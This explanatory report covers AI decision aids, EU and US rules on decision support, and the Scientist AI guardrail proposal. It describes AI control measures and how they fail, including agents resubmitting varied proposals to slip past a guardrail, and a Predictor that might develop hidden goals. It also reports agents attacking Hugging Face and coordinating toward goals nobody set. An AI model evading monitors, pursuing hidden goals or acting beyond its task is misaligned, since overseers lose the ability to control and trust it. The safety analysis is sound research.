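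| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25% each | 1 gets 40%, 2 gets 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 1 gets 20%, 2 gets 40% | 34% each |

Whatever its rival does, each company sells more by staying silent, so consumers learn nothing. If the two companies coordinated, they would both reveal the truth and sell more. The problem disappears if each company can test its rival's drug as well as its own. In general, competition is guaranteed not to reduce information only if each adviser alone could add any information that all of them could provide together.

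Two rival aids would therefore need access to the same data and permission to examine every option. If one had only naval reports and the other only diplomatic cables, the guarantee would no longer hold. The aids would also need to differ in more than the side they are told to argue, because two copies of one model learned from the same material and may overlook the same things.

The guarantee also assumes that information takes no money or effort to produce and that nobody can hide a rival's facts among many useless ones. The second assumption is doubtful for human readers, because in the persuasion experiments a single AI made about 37 checkable claims in one conversation. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, people who saw two opposing AI outputs did no better than people working unaided.

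Experimental results are more favourable when the task is simple. *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) reports that adding a second adviser gave the person deciding more information, though not full information, and led to better results. More competing advisers may help further. In the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), where each adviser promotes its own proposal, disclosure increases with the number of advisers but becomes complete only as that number approaches infinity.

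Every added aid takes time, however. The conversations in the 2026 experiments had a median length of 14 minutes, so consulting two aids at that rate would take 28 minutes, not counting the time to compare them. A cabinet could spend that long on each important decision, but pilots with less than a minute or a crew with 20 problems an hour could not.

### Spot checks against sources

Officials can also pick some of the aid's statements at random and compare them with the original documents. If a share s of the statements is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false statement is

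1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

In the conspiracy experiments, about 23% of GPT-4o's checkable claims were false when it could lie in support of a theory. Checking ten claims would catch at least one false one 92% of the time. When it was told to be truthful, about 6% were false, and checking ten would catch one only 46% of the time. If every statement were true, checking would find nothing wrong, however misleading the selection of facts was. The prosecutor would pass every check, because he reports each result honestly.

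To detect selection, officials have to sample what the aid left out. Suppose it collected 200 reports and showed the cabinet 12, all of which supported an escort. If an official drew 20 of the other 188 at random and half of them counted against an escort, the cabinet would have good reason to distrust the selection. This check fails if the aid also controls which reports enter the collection, so someone else would need to record everything that came in.

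In the fact-checking experiments described earlier, people took between about half a minute and two and a half minutes to judge a claim against the evidence provided. Ten checks would take roughly five to 25 minutes, and reading the 20 omitted reports perhaps another 20 minutes. Several officials could divide the work. If there is no time before a decision, they can do the sampling afterwards, which can show whether to trust the aid with the next one.

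## Where the law separates supporting a decision from making it

Officials can learn how much an aid influences them by sampling its output afterwards, but regulators often have to classify an aid before anyone uses it. EU data protection law, the EU's AI Act and the American rules on medical software each draw a line between supporting a decision and making it. These laws cover matters such as loans and medical treatment and would not govern the cabinet in the strait dispute, but in those areas too, a person can keep formal authority over a decision that software effectively makes.

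### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and provides them to lenders. After it passed on negative information about one woman, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its partners, who made the decisions. The maker of any aid that computes without recommending could use the same defence.

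The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which decided it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court split this rule into three conditions and found that the score met them all.

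The first condition was that there be a decision, a word the judges read broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The second was that the decision rest solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring did. The third was that it significantly affect the person. On this condition, the judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. They concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

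Which act they called the decision mattered. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank could have argued that an employee took part, so the decision was not solely automated. That argument doesn't work for the score, which exists before the employee sees the file.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, the woman could not use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain the logic behind it. The bank could not explain it either, because lenders generally don't have that information.

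The judgment does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. The judges left the German court to determine whether German law gave SCHUFA such authorisation.

Under the judgment, an aid that only computes is not exempt just because it makes no recommendation. If officers cancelled nearly every flight above a certain risk figure, the software that calculated the figure would have much the same role as SCHUFA's. But a score that a lender weighs against substantial other evidence would probably fall outside the ruling. The judges did not set a percentage for how "strongly" a lender must rely on the score. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. The same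 score could therefore be a decision at one bank and not at another, and SCHUFA's duties depend partly on what its customers do.

The finding about refusals is also an imperfect measure of the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores (the numbers are invented). If its officers would have refused 90 of them without seeing the score, the score adds only five refusals, but if they would have refused 40, it adds 55. The bank refuses low-scoring applicants in "almost all cases" either way, but the score influences its decisions much more in the second.

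### Four exemptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including duties on accuracy and human oversight. One route into this class is a list of uses in eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement. Evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals is on the list, while evaluating companies is not. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm and does at least one of the following:

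- performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data, an example given by the law firm Freshfields;
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detects patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier patterns, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

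The exemptions for improving completed work and detecting deviations both require the person to finish the work before the software acts on it, as with the medical checkers. One of the Act's recitals gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher's grades depart from that teacher's usual pattern. A checker that comments while the person is still working may not qualify. The exemption for preparatory tasks could cover an aid that only gathers information.

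None of this exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their economic situation, health or behaviour. A tool that predicts whether an applicant will repay is therefore always high-risk, even if it only informs a loan officer who decides before seeing the prediction.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), requiring a person to approve the output is not enough to exempt a system from the high-risk class, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. That involvement matters only as evidence that the task really is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission wants all four exemptions read narrowly.

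A company could try to avoid the rules by selling one module that collects facts about applicants and another that compares them, and claiming an exemption for each. The European Commission treats the two as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. A preparatory function keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how someone examines the case. An aid that recommends nothing could still fail this condition if its choice of true facts steers officials.

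Classification depends on the purpose the provider gives the system in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If the terms of service exclude credit decisions but the advertising shows a loan officer using the tool, the European Commission would still consider it high-risk. This makes false labels harder to defend, but classification doesn't depend on how often loan officers defer to the tool.

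These guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk duties after delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Duties for the listed uses, including credit, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so it is the more important of the two lines for a bank until the high-risk duties begin.

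### When American doctors can review the software's reasons

In the United States, the classification turns on whether software for doctors is a medical device, which would bring it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
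2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Criterion 3 allows recommendations, so the legal line between supporting a decision and making it differs from the line between restricted and recommending aids. The FDA accepts even a list of treatments in order of priority. On this view, a doctor who receives a ranking and the reasons for it can still be the one who decides.

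Criterion 1 has little to do with who makes the decision. The safety net in German breast screening analyses X-ray images, so the FDA would classify similar software as a device even though the radiologist reads the images first.

The 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* explained how the agency interpreted the criteria. The agency was mainly concerned about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. It thought people were more likely to accept a suggestion without considering other information when the software gave a single answer instead of a list, and that urgency made the bias worse. Software that gave one specific answer or supported a time-critical decision therefore failed criterion 3. Software for time-critical decisions also failed criterion 4, because a professional was unlikely to have time to review the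 basis for its advice.

The agency revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced the revision on 29 January. The table compares the 2022 version with the current one, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
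| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA extends the same leniency to some scores |
| Time-critical decision | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4, and many of the examples still list criterion 3 too |
| Explaining the basis | Describe inputs, logic, data and validation | A similar list, but with detail suited to the user and without information overload |

The change for single recommendations has a practical reason. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the old approach seemed to require a list of options even when only one was appropriate. Adding options just to fill the list would waste a doctor's time and could make a bad option look acceptable. But the software now has to determine that only one option is appropriate, which is a large part of the decision. A doctor who sees one antibiotic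 may never find out that the software ruled out another for a poor reason.

The FDA's leniency also leaves the law unchanged. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find it unclear why the agency did not simply broaden its reading of criterion 3. For now, developers get the same result as a broader reading would have given them, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that the FDA can withdraw its leniency for a product or a whole category.

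Neither version defines "time-critical", and the FDA's examples give only a rough idea of what it means. The agency would be lenient towards software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant, but not towards software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. The limit for predictions presumably lies somewhere between 24 hours and 90 days. Even 24 hours is far longer than the half minute at which information alone seems to become inadequate for pilots, though a doctor with a full ward can't spend the whole day on one patient.

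The time-critical criterion is close to the speed test, since a right to review advice is of little use without time to do so. The FDA regulates urgent software as a device rather than limiting it to information, so the manufacturer may need clearance or approval before selling it. Because doctors lack time to check the software, they have to rely on evidence that it is safe and effective. Pilots similarly follow a collision avoidance system's commands because the system has a good record.

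### One checker under all three rules

Suppose a loan officer drafts a decision and a tool flags any problems it finds. A doctor uses a tool of the same design to check a draft treatment plan. The American rules cover only the doctor's case. The four EU exemptions matter mainly for the loan officer's, because medical software in the EU usually comes under product safety law instead. The table applies the rules to three kinds of flag. Most of the tools in it are invented, so a court or regulator could disagree with some of the answers.

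| What the tool flags | Loan officer: Article 22 | Loan officer: Article 6(3) | Doctor: US criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip, such as a wrong income figure or a duplicate test | Probably not a decision, unless a flag nearly always leads to refusal | Probably exempt, as an improvement to completed work | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis |
| A departure from the bank's past decisions or from clinical guidelines | Depends on how strongly the bank draws on the flag | Exempt only if the comparison involves no profiling | Probably not a device, on the same condition |
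| A prediction that the applicant will default or an alarm that the patient has sepsis | A decision if the bank draws strongly on it | High-risk, because it profiles the applicant | A device, because the alarm is specific and urgent |

Comparing a draft decision with past ones is the hardest case under Article 6(3). To find that the bank usually approves people like this applicant, the tool has to identify similar applicants. If it does so by evaluating her finances, it is probably profiling her, and the exemption for detecting deviations no longer applies. A tool that only checked whether the officer had skipped a step would be more likely to be exempt.

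Applying *OQ v Land Hessen* to the loan officer's tool is uncertain for another reason. The score in that case passed from one company to another, which left the applicant with nobody who could explain it. A bank that runs its own checker can explain its flags, so a court might be less willing to treat a flag as a separate decision. The court could still examine whether the bank's final decision was automated in practice.

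The American examples show how easily a check becomes advice. Under the FDA's approach, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, falls outside the device rules if it also meets criterion 4. A doctor who knows that low potassium makes digoxin more dangerous hardly needs to be told to wait. The same rule applies to an alert that spots a duplicate test and explicitly advises the doctor to cancel it, much as AI Consult advised an officer to stop a drug. But software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote is a device, because it names a specific treatment for an urgent problem.

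Under all three sets of rules, a person's final signature is not enough to show that a tool only supports a decision, but the rules differ in which facts would change a tool's status. If the bank began to refuse every flagged applicant, the tool could count as making the decision under Article 22, but it would probably keep its exemption under Article 6(3) because its provider's stated purpose would not have changed. If the provider added a default prediction, the tool would lose that exemption even if officers ignored the prediction. If the doctor's tool moved from a routine clinic to an emergency department, its American classification could change even though the software and its advice stayed the same.

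### When the label and the influence come apart

A tool that is exempt under Article 6(3) could change more outcomes than a high-risk one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bank uses an exempt tool that flags missing documents, and another uses a high-risk tool that predicts defaults. Each tool flags 100 draft approvals in a month. At the first bank, asking the applicant for a document takes longer than refusing the loan, so officers refuse 90 of the flagged applications. At the second, officers reread the files and refuse five.

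The high-risk label still has a use, because officers at the second bank could start following the predictions next year, and a provider has to know its duties before selling the tool. But the label is a forecast of how much harm a type of tool might do, so it can't replace a measurement of how much the tool controls decisions. Article 22 is better suited to the first bank, since that bank refuses 90% of flagged applications. However, an applicant can't easily find out that figure. In the SCHUFA case, a court had to establish how banks used the score.

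In the United States, software can satisfy criterion 4 even if its users review very little. The criterion concerns whether the software is meant to make review possible, and the FDA suggests testing this with users only in some cases. A doctor may not open reasons that are one click away, just as some participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment did not, and the software's legal status would be the same either way.

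The FDA is concerned with which facts are selected as well as whether they are true. It expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", and it expects the software to point out missing data. An adviser who selected facts like the prosecutor in the persuasion model would have trouble meeting that standard if a reviewer knew what else he could have investigated.

Banks could measure the influence directly by keeping each officer's draft from before the flag. Suppose reviewers at the first bank find that in 20 of the 100 cases the document was in the file all along. Even if officers refused all 80 of the other applicants, they must have refused at least

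90 − 80 = 10

people after a false flag. That is over-reliance in at least half of the cases where the tool was wrong, under an exemption meant for tools that pose no significant risk.

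## Scientist AI: a proposal for advanced systems that answer but do not act

The aids described so far do narrow jobs, such as checking a diagnosis or flagging a loan. Some researchers want to restrict AI systems far more capable than people in a similar way, so that they answer questions on any subject but never act. These researchers worry less about people rubber-stamping AI advice than about an AI that pursues its own goals. In the best-developed version of the idea, Scientist AI, the system would also check other AI systems' planned actions and block any it rates as too dangerous.

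### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for AI that answers but does not act in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that the organisation had overlooked a safer design, which he called *tool AI*. His example was Google Maps, which plans a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An *agent* would carry out the plan itself.

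Karnofsky's tool would calculate which action best served the user's aim and display it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Because this is a recommendation, the tool is not a restricted aid in the sense used so far. A cabinet that used it could still end up approving whatever it recommended.

An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. If a capable oracle had goals, it might choose its answers for their effects rather than their accuracy. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two ways to prevent this.

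One is to limit what the oracle can say. Suppose it must choose one of eight dates on which the neighbour's fleet might sail. It can't add a persuasive speech to its answer, but it could still pick the date that would alarm the cabinet most.

The other design removes the oracle's incentive to influence events. Before anyone reads an answer, a random device locks it away in, say, 1% of cases. The developers later compare the locked answers with what happened, and reward the oracle only for how accurate those answers were. An answer that nobody reads can't change anything, so the oracle does best by predicting accurately. However, its answers describe what would happen if the cabinet received no answer. The developers would also get little feedback, because if a cabinet asked 200 questions a year, only about two answers would be locked away.

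### Why tools might lose to agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such restrictions would not survive competition. An agent can go straight to the next step without waiting, as a tool must, for a person to read its answer and act on it. The battle management experiments support this point, because any work left to people limits how much the whole process can speed up.

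Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which computations to run and which data to collect. Suppose a 1,024-metre cable has a break somewhere, and a test at any point shows which side the break is on. An agent that chooses where to test can halve the remaining length each time and find the right metre in ten tests. A system given the results of ten tests at random places would still have about 170 metres to search, on average.

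A tool could suggest where to test next, but a person would have to approve each test. If each approval took an hour, a search with ten tests would take ten hours.

This argument is based on how machine learning works and doesn't establish how large an agent's advantage would be in a given case. The advantage is probably largest where a system can run thousands of quick, low-risk trials. A cabinet that makes one move every twelve hours can't experiment on its neighbour, so an agent would gain less there from choosing its own data.

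### How Scientist AI would answer a question

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. The system would combine a world model, which generates theories about what caused the observed data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Suppose the cabinet asks whether the neighbour's supply ships will sail within three days. The world model produces three theories, and for each one the inference machine estimates how likely the ships are to sail.

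| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that the ships sail |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet is on exercise | 60% | 20% |
| A blockade is coming | 30% | 90% |
| Something else | 10% | 10% |

The answer is the weighted average:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.40.

A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have answered 20%. Bengio and his co-authors hope to avoid overconfident predictions by taking all the theories into account.

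Scientist AI would have no goals and would not carry plans over from one question to the next. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build it, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, meaning the actions open to a system. LawZero wants to increase the system's intelligence while limiting its goal-directedness and the actions it can take.

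*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how training could achieve this. The paper is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe under stated conditions. It concerns the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities.

The training data would separate facts from claims. If an admiral says that the fleet is only on exercise, the data would record that she said so, and the Predictor would separately estimate how likely her claim is to be true. This should let it learn from human writing without adopting the writers' beliefs and aims.

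Training would also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property Bengio and his co-authors call *consequence invariance*. Developers may record later events and use them to train a new version, but only as further data to explain. They may not choose a version based on how good the results of its answers were.

This rule gives up part of the advantage Gwern saw in agents, which can learn directly from the results of their own actions. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilities are enough to design good experiments, so scientific discovery doesn't require an agent trained by trial and error. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches at the scale they have in mind.

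They foresee three uses: helping scientists with research, helping to build more capable AI safely, and acting as a *guardrail* that checks the actions of AI agents. They also concede that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to achieve a goal, doing it and reporting the result. Preventing this would take security measures and laws as well as good design.

Even a user with no bad intentions could ask which of three responses to the neighbour is most likely to keep the strait open, and the answer would be a ranking. Whether Scientist AI makes recommendations therefore depends on which questions people may ask it, as well as on how its developers trained it.

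### When two different predictions would both come true

A prediction can change the event it describes, so two different predictions can each be accurate if given. Suppose the cabinet will send an escort if the Predictor gives an 80% chance of a blockade, and the escort would provoke the neighbour into a blockade 80% of the time. If the Predictor gives a 10% chance instead, the cabinet will wait, and a blockade will follow 10% of the time.

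The 2025 proposal suggests asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no effect on the world, which resembles Armstrong and O'Rorke's locked answers. In the safety case, ordinary code called the *scaffold* surrounds the Predictor and chooses between such predictions by explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to prefer the prediction with the lower probability of harm.

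Under that rule, the system would report 10%, and the cabinet would keep the escort at home. This may well be the better outcome, but whoever wrote the rule chose it, and the cabinet may think it has only received a forecast. Choosing which true prediction to report can determine a decision, just as choosing which true facts to report can. Here the system could simply report the chance of a blockade both with and without an escort, and leave the choice to the cabinet.

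### The guardrail rule

As a guardrail, the Predictor estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one of several layers of protection. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before the installation goes ahead.

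The safety case defines the rule precisely for the Predictor's own answers. People first describe a harmful event. Let p₀ be the estimated probability of that event if the system withholds an answer, and p₁ the probability if it releases it. The increase in risk is

ln [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

and the system withholds the answer if this is at least α, a threshold set in advance. If the risk falls, the increase counts as zero. The same rule can apply to an agent's actions if there is a cautious default to fall back on.

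Because the rule compares odds, it responds to relative changes in risk. Suppose the threshold α is 1. An action that raises the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 scores about 1.10, so the system blocks it. An action that raises it from 30% to 50% scores about 0.85, so the system allows it, although the increase is a hundred times larger in percentage points. The rule may suit catastrophes that are very unlikely to begin with, but in a tense dispute, where the risk is already high, the threshold would have to be much lower.

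Small risks can also accumulate. With α at 0.1, fifty actions that each score just under the limit could together add almost 5 to the log-odds of harm, if their effects are additive. That would raise a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could combine into a larger effect, and they require a separate limit on the risk of the whole deployment. They do not specify how to divide that limit among individual answers.

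The rule also depends on withholding being the safe choice. In an aircraft's collision avoidance system, blocking a command to climb could kill everyone on board. According to the safety case, such situations need a separate analysis.

### A veto settles most of the decisions

A guardrail with a veto decides whether the actions it checks go ahead, so it is more than a verification-only aid, even though it proposes nothing.

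Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions an hour, and the guardrail flags 0.1% of them and refers those to people (again, the numbers are invented). People see ten actions an hour, and the guardrail decides the other 9,990. If it instead blocks the flagged actions and switches to a default, people may not see even those ten.

One reviewer could give the ten cases careful attention, at six minutes each. But if five of the 10,000 actions would do serious harm and the guardrail catches four, the reviewer sorts four real dangers from six false alarms while the fifth harmful action goes ahead unseen. This would happen about 24 times a day. If staff also read 100 randomly chosen unflagged actions every hour, they would have only a 1% chance of finding the one missed that hour.

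This arrangement fails the control test for the actions that the guardrail allows, because no person checks them for its mistakes. The fact-checking system at Google DeepMind had the same weakness with the sentences it handled without human review.

A veto can also determine which option is chosen. If an agent drafts plans for a protest, an escort and a blockade, and the guardrail blocks two, the cabinet receives only one plan to approve.

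An agent may also try again after a refusal. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful proposals and the agent submits 100 different versions of one, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

assuming the misses are independent. Related proposals will often fail for the same reason, which would lower this figure, but an agent that learns from each refusal could raise it.

### Who sets the threshold

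People would still set the threshold, and this is a more substantial power than it may seem. Suppose an action brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it does harm, and p is the probability of harm. The action is worth allowing if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means that p must be below

B / (B + L).

Someone who considers the harm 999 times as large as the benefit should block anything with a risk above 0.1%, while someone who considers it 99 times as large should set the limit at 1%. Whoever chooses the limit therefore decides how much risk to accept for a given benefit, in thousands of cases at once.

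The safety case treats the choice of risk threshold as a value judgement that belongs to people, and assigns it to the system's designers. The designers also have to describe the harmful event, which Bengio and his co-authors call a very difficult question and leave unresolved. By contrast, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), a sympathetic account of LawZero's work, describes the goal as giving control to the people who use and deploy AI rather than to the few companies that build it. If a cabinet rents a guardrail whose threshold the manufacturer has fixed, the manufacturer has decided how much risk the country will take.

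Human time also limits the choice. The table shows what one reviewer would face if everything flagged went to a person.

| Share of 10,000 actions flagged | Actions people see in an hour | Actions settled without them | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 36 seconds |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 3.6 seconds |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 0.36 seconds |

A stricter threshold sends more actions to human reviewers and leaves them less time for each, unless the organisation hires more reviewers or lets the system block actions without review. An organisation in a hurry has a reason to loosen the threshold until its staff can handle the workload, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

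People can still decide what counts as harm, set the limit, choose the default and give the agents their tasks, which is closer to the work of legislators than of judges. This gives them real authority only if they can see what effect their rule has. For that, they would need records of both blocked and allowed actions, and someone with time to examine a sample.

### Seventy thousand messages

The volumes in these examples are not far-fetched. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, reading them would take

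70,000 × 10 / 3,600 ≈ 194 hours,

or more than 24 eight-hour days for one person. Ten seconds is also optimistic for a file of any length.

A guardrail that flagged 0.1% of them would leave a person 70 items to read, which would take about 12 minutes. But a message that looks harmless on its own can be part of a plan. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio writes that agents in that summer's incidents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. To catch such coordination, a checker has to judge how thousands of messages fit together, and verifying its conclusion would take a person much more than 12 minutes of reading.

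### What LawZero has built

By late 2026, LawZero had published much more argument than evidence. The safety case specifies what the system that separates facts from claims must do, but gives no finished algorithm for it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, LawZero's summary of the paper, describes the experiments as proposals.

In late November, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper. It found that existing language models could often tell when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The finding is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but the paper didn't test a guardrail. The page didn't list the safety case, so it may be incomplete.

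The organisation does have money for larger experiments. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports a further C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

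There is therefore no published figure for how many harmful actions the guardrail catches, how many harmless ones it blocks or how long it takes, so neither the control test nor the speed test can give a result.

### Can the checker keep up with what it checks?

A guardrail may need to be as capable as the agent it oversees, because a weaker system might not understand what a clever plan would do. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some AI systems, no efficient external filter can reliably catch harmful behaviour. They add that even under the Scientist AI proposal, a guardrail must match the intelligence of what it checks, and they ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent at all.

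The 2025 proposal answers part of this. It favors not building highly capable agents, and offers the guardrail as a pragmatic precaution in case society builds them anyway. It also predicts that Scientist AI, which doesn't exist yet, would become safer and more accurate with more computing power.

Matching the agent could take a lot of computing power. If each check used as much as the action it examined, a fixed computing budget would cover half as many actions. If only consequential actions were checked, and they made up 5% of the total, the checks would add only 5% to the computing power used. But another rule would then be needed to identify consequential actions, and any it missed would bypass the guardrail.

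### Could goals emerge anyway?

A system trained only to predict might still develop goals, perhaps because pursuing them happened to improve its predictions during training. Bengio and his co-authors reply that training does not reward the system for influencing the world, and that the system keeps no memory between questions that it could use to pursue a plan. A Predictor that concealed a danger would also have to make many coordinated errors, which would reduce its accuracy.

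They support this with a mathematical bound. Take all the possible Predictors with about the same training score. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any such group before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most

C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines if C is assumed to be finite, so the bound's usefulness depends on how large R and C are. The paper gives reasons to expect both to be small but states that neither can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but they could not prove it correct.

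In one of the paper's examples, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before a certain large-scale harm occurred. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents these numbers as illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in one system often share a cause. If a single blind spot, with a 1% chance of arising, produced all 10,000 errors, the probability would be 1%.

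The bound also covers only hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by missing data, or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. LawZero is now researching agentic extensions, so the part of the system that acts may soon need its own safety case.

### Would rivals accept the limit?

A company or country that used only non-agentic AI might lose to one that used agents. Bengio and his co-authors agree that competition pushes developers towards more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits of AI without the dangerous kind of agent. If Gwern is right that agents are also better at producing those benefits, countries would have to give up more under an agreement, and it would be harder to keep.

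Competitors would have to change less to adopt the guardrail, because they can keep their agents and add a check. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes a tool attached to existing models as LawZero's immediate goal. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio explains that LawZero has shifted its research towards goals that could have an impact sooner, because he now expects things to go wrong earlier than he did before the Hugging Face incident. He also wants developers to stop training more capable systems that they don't know how to control.

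A guardrail that blocks or delays useful actions still puts its owner at a disadvantage. The owner can fix this without removing the guardrail, by raising the threshold until it blocks almost nothing. Competitors and the public would see that the owner had a guardrail, but they would not know how much it allowed unless an outside inspector could check the setting.
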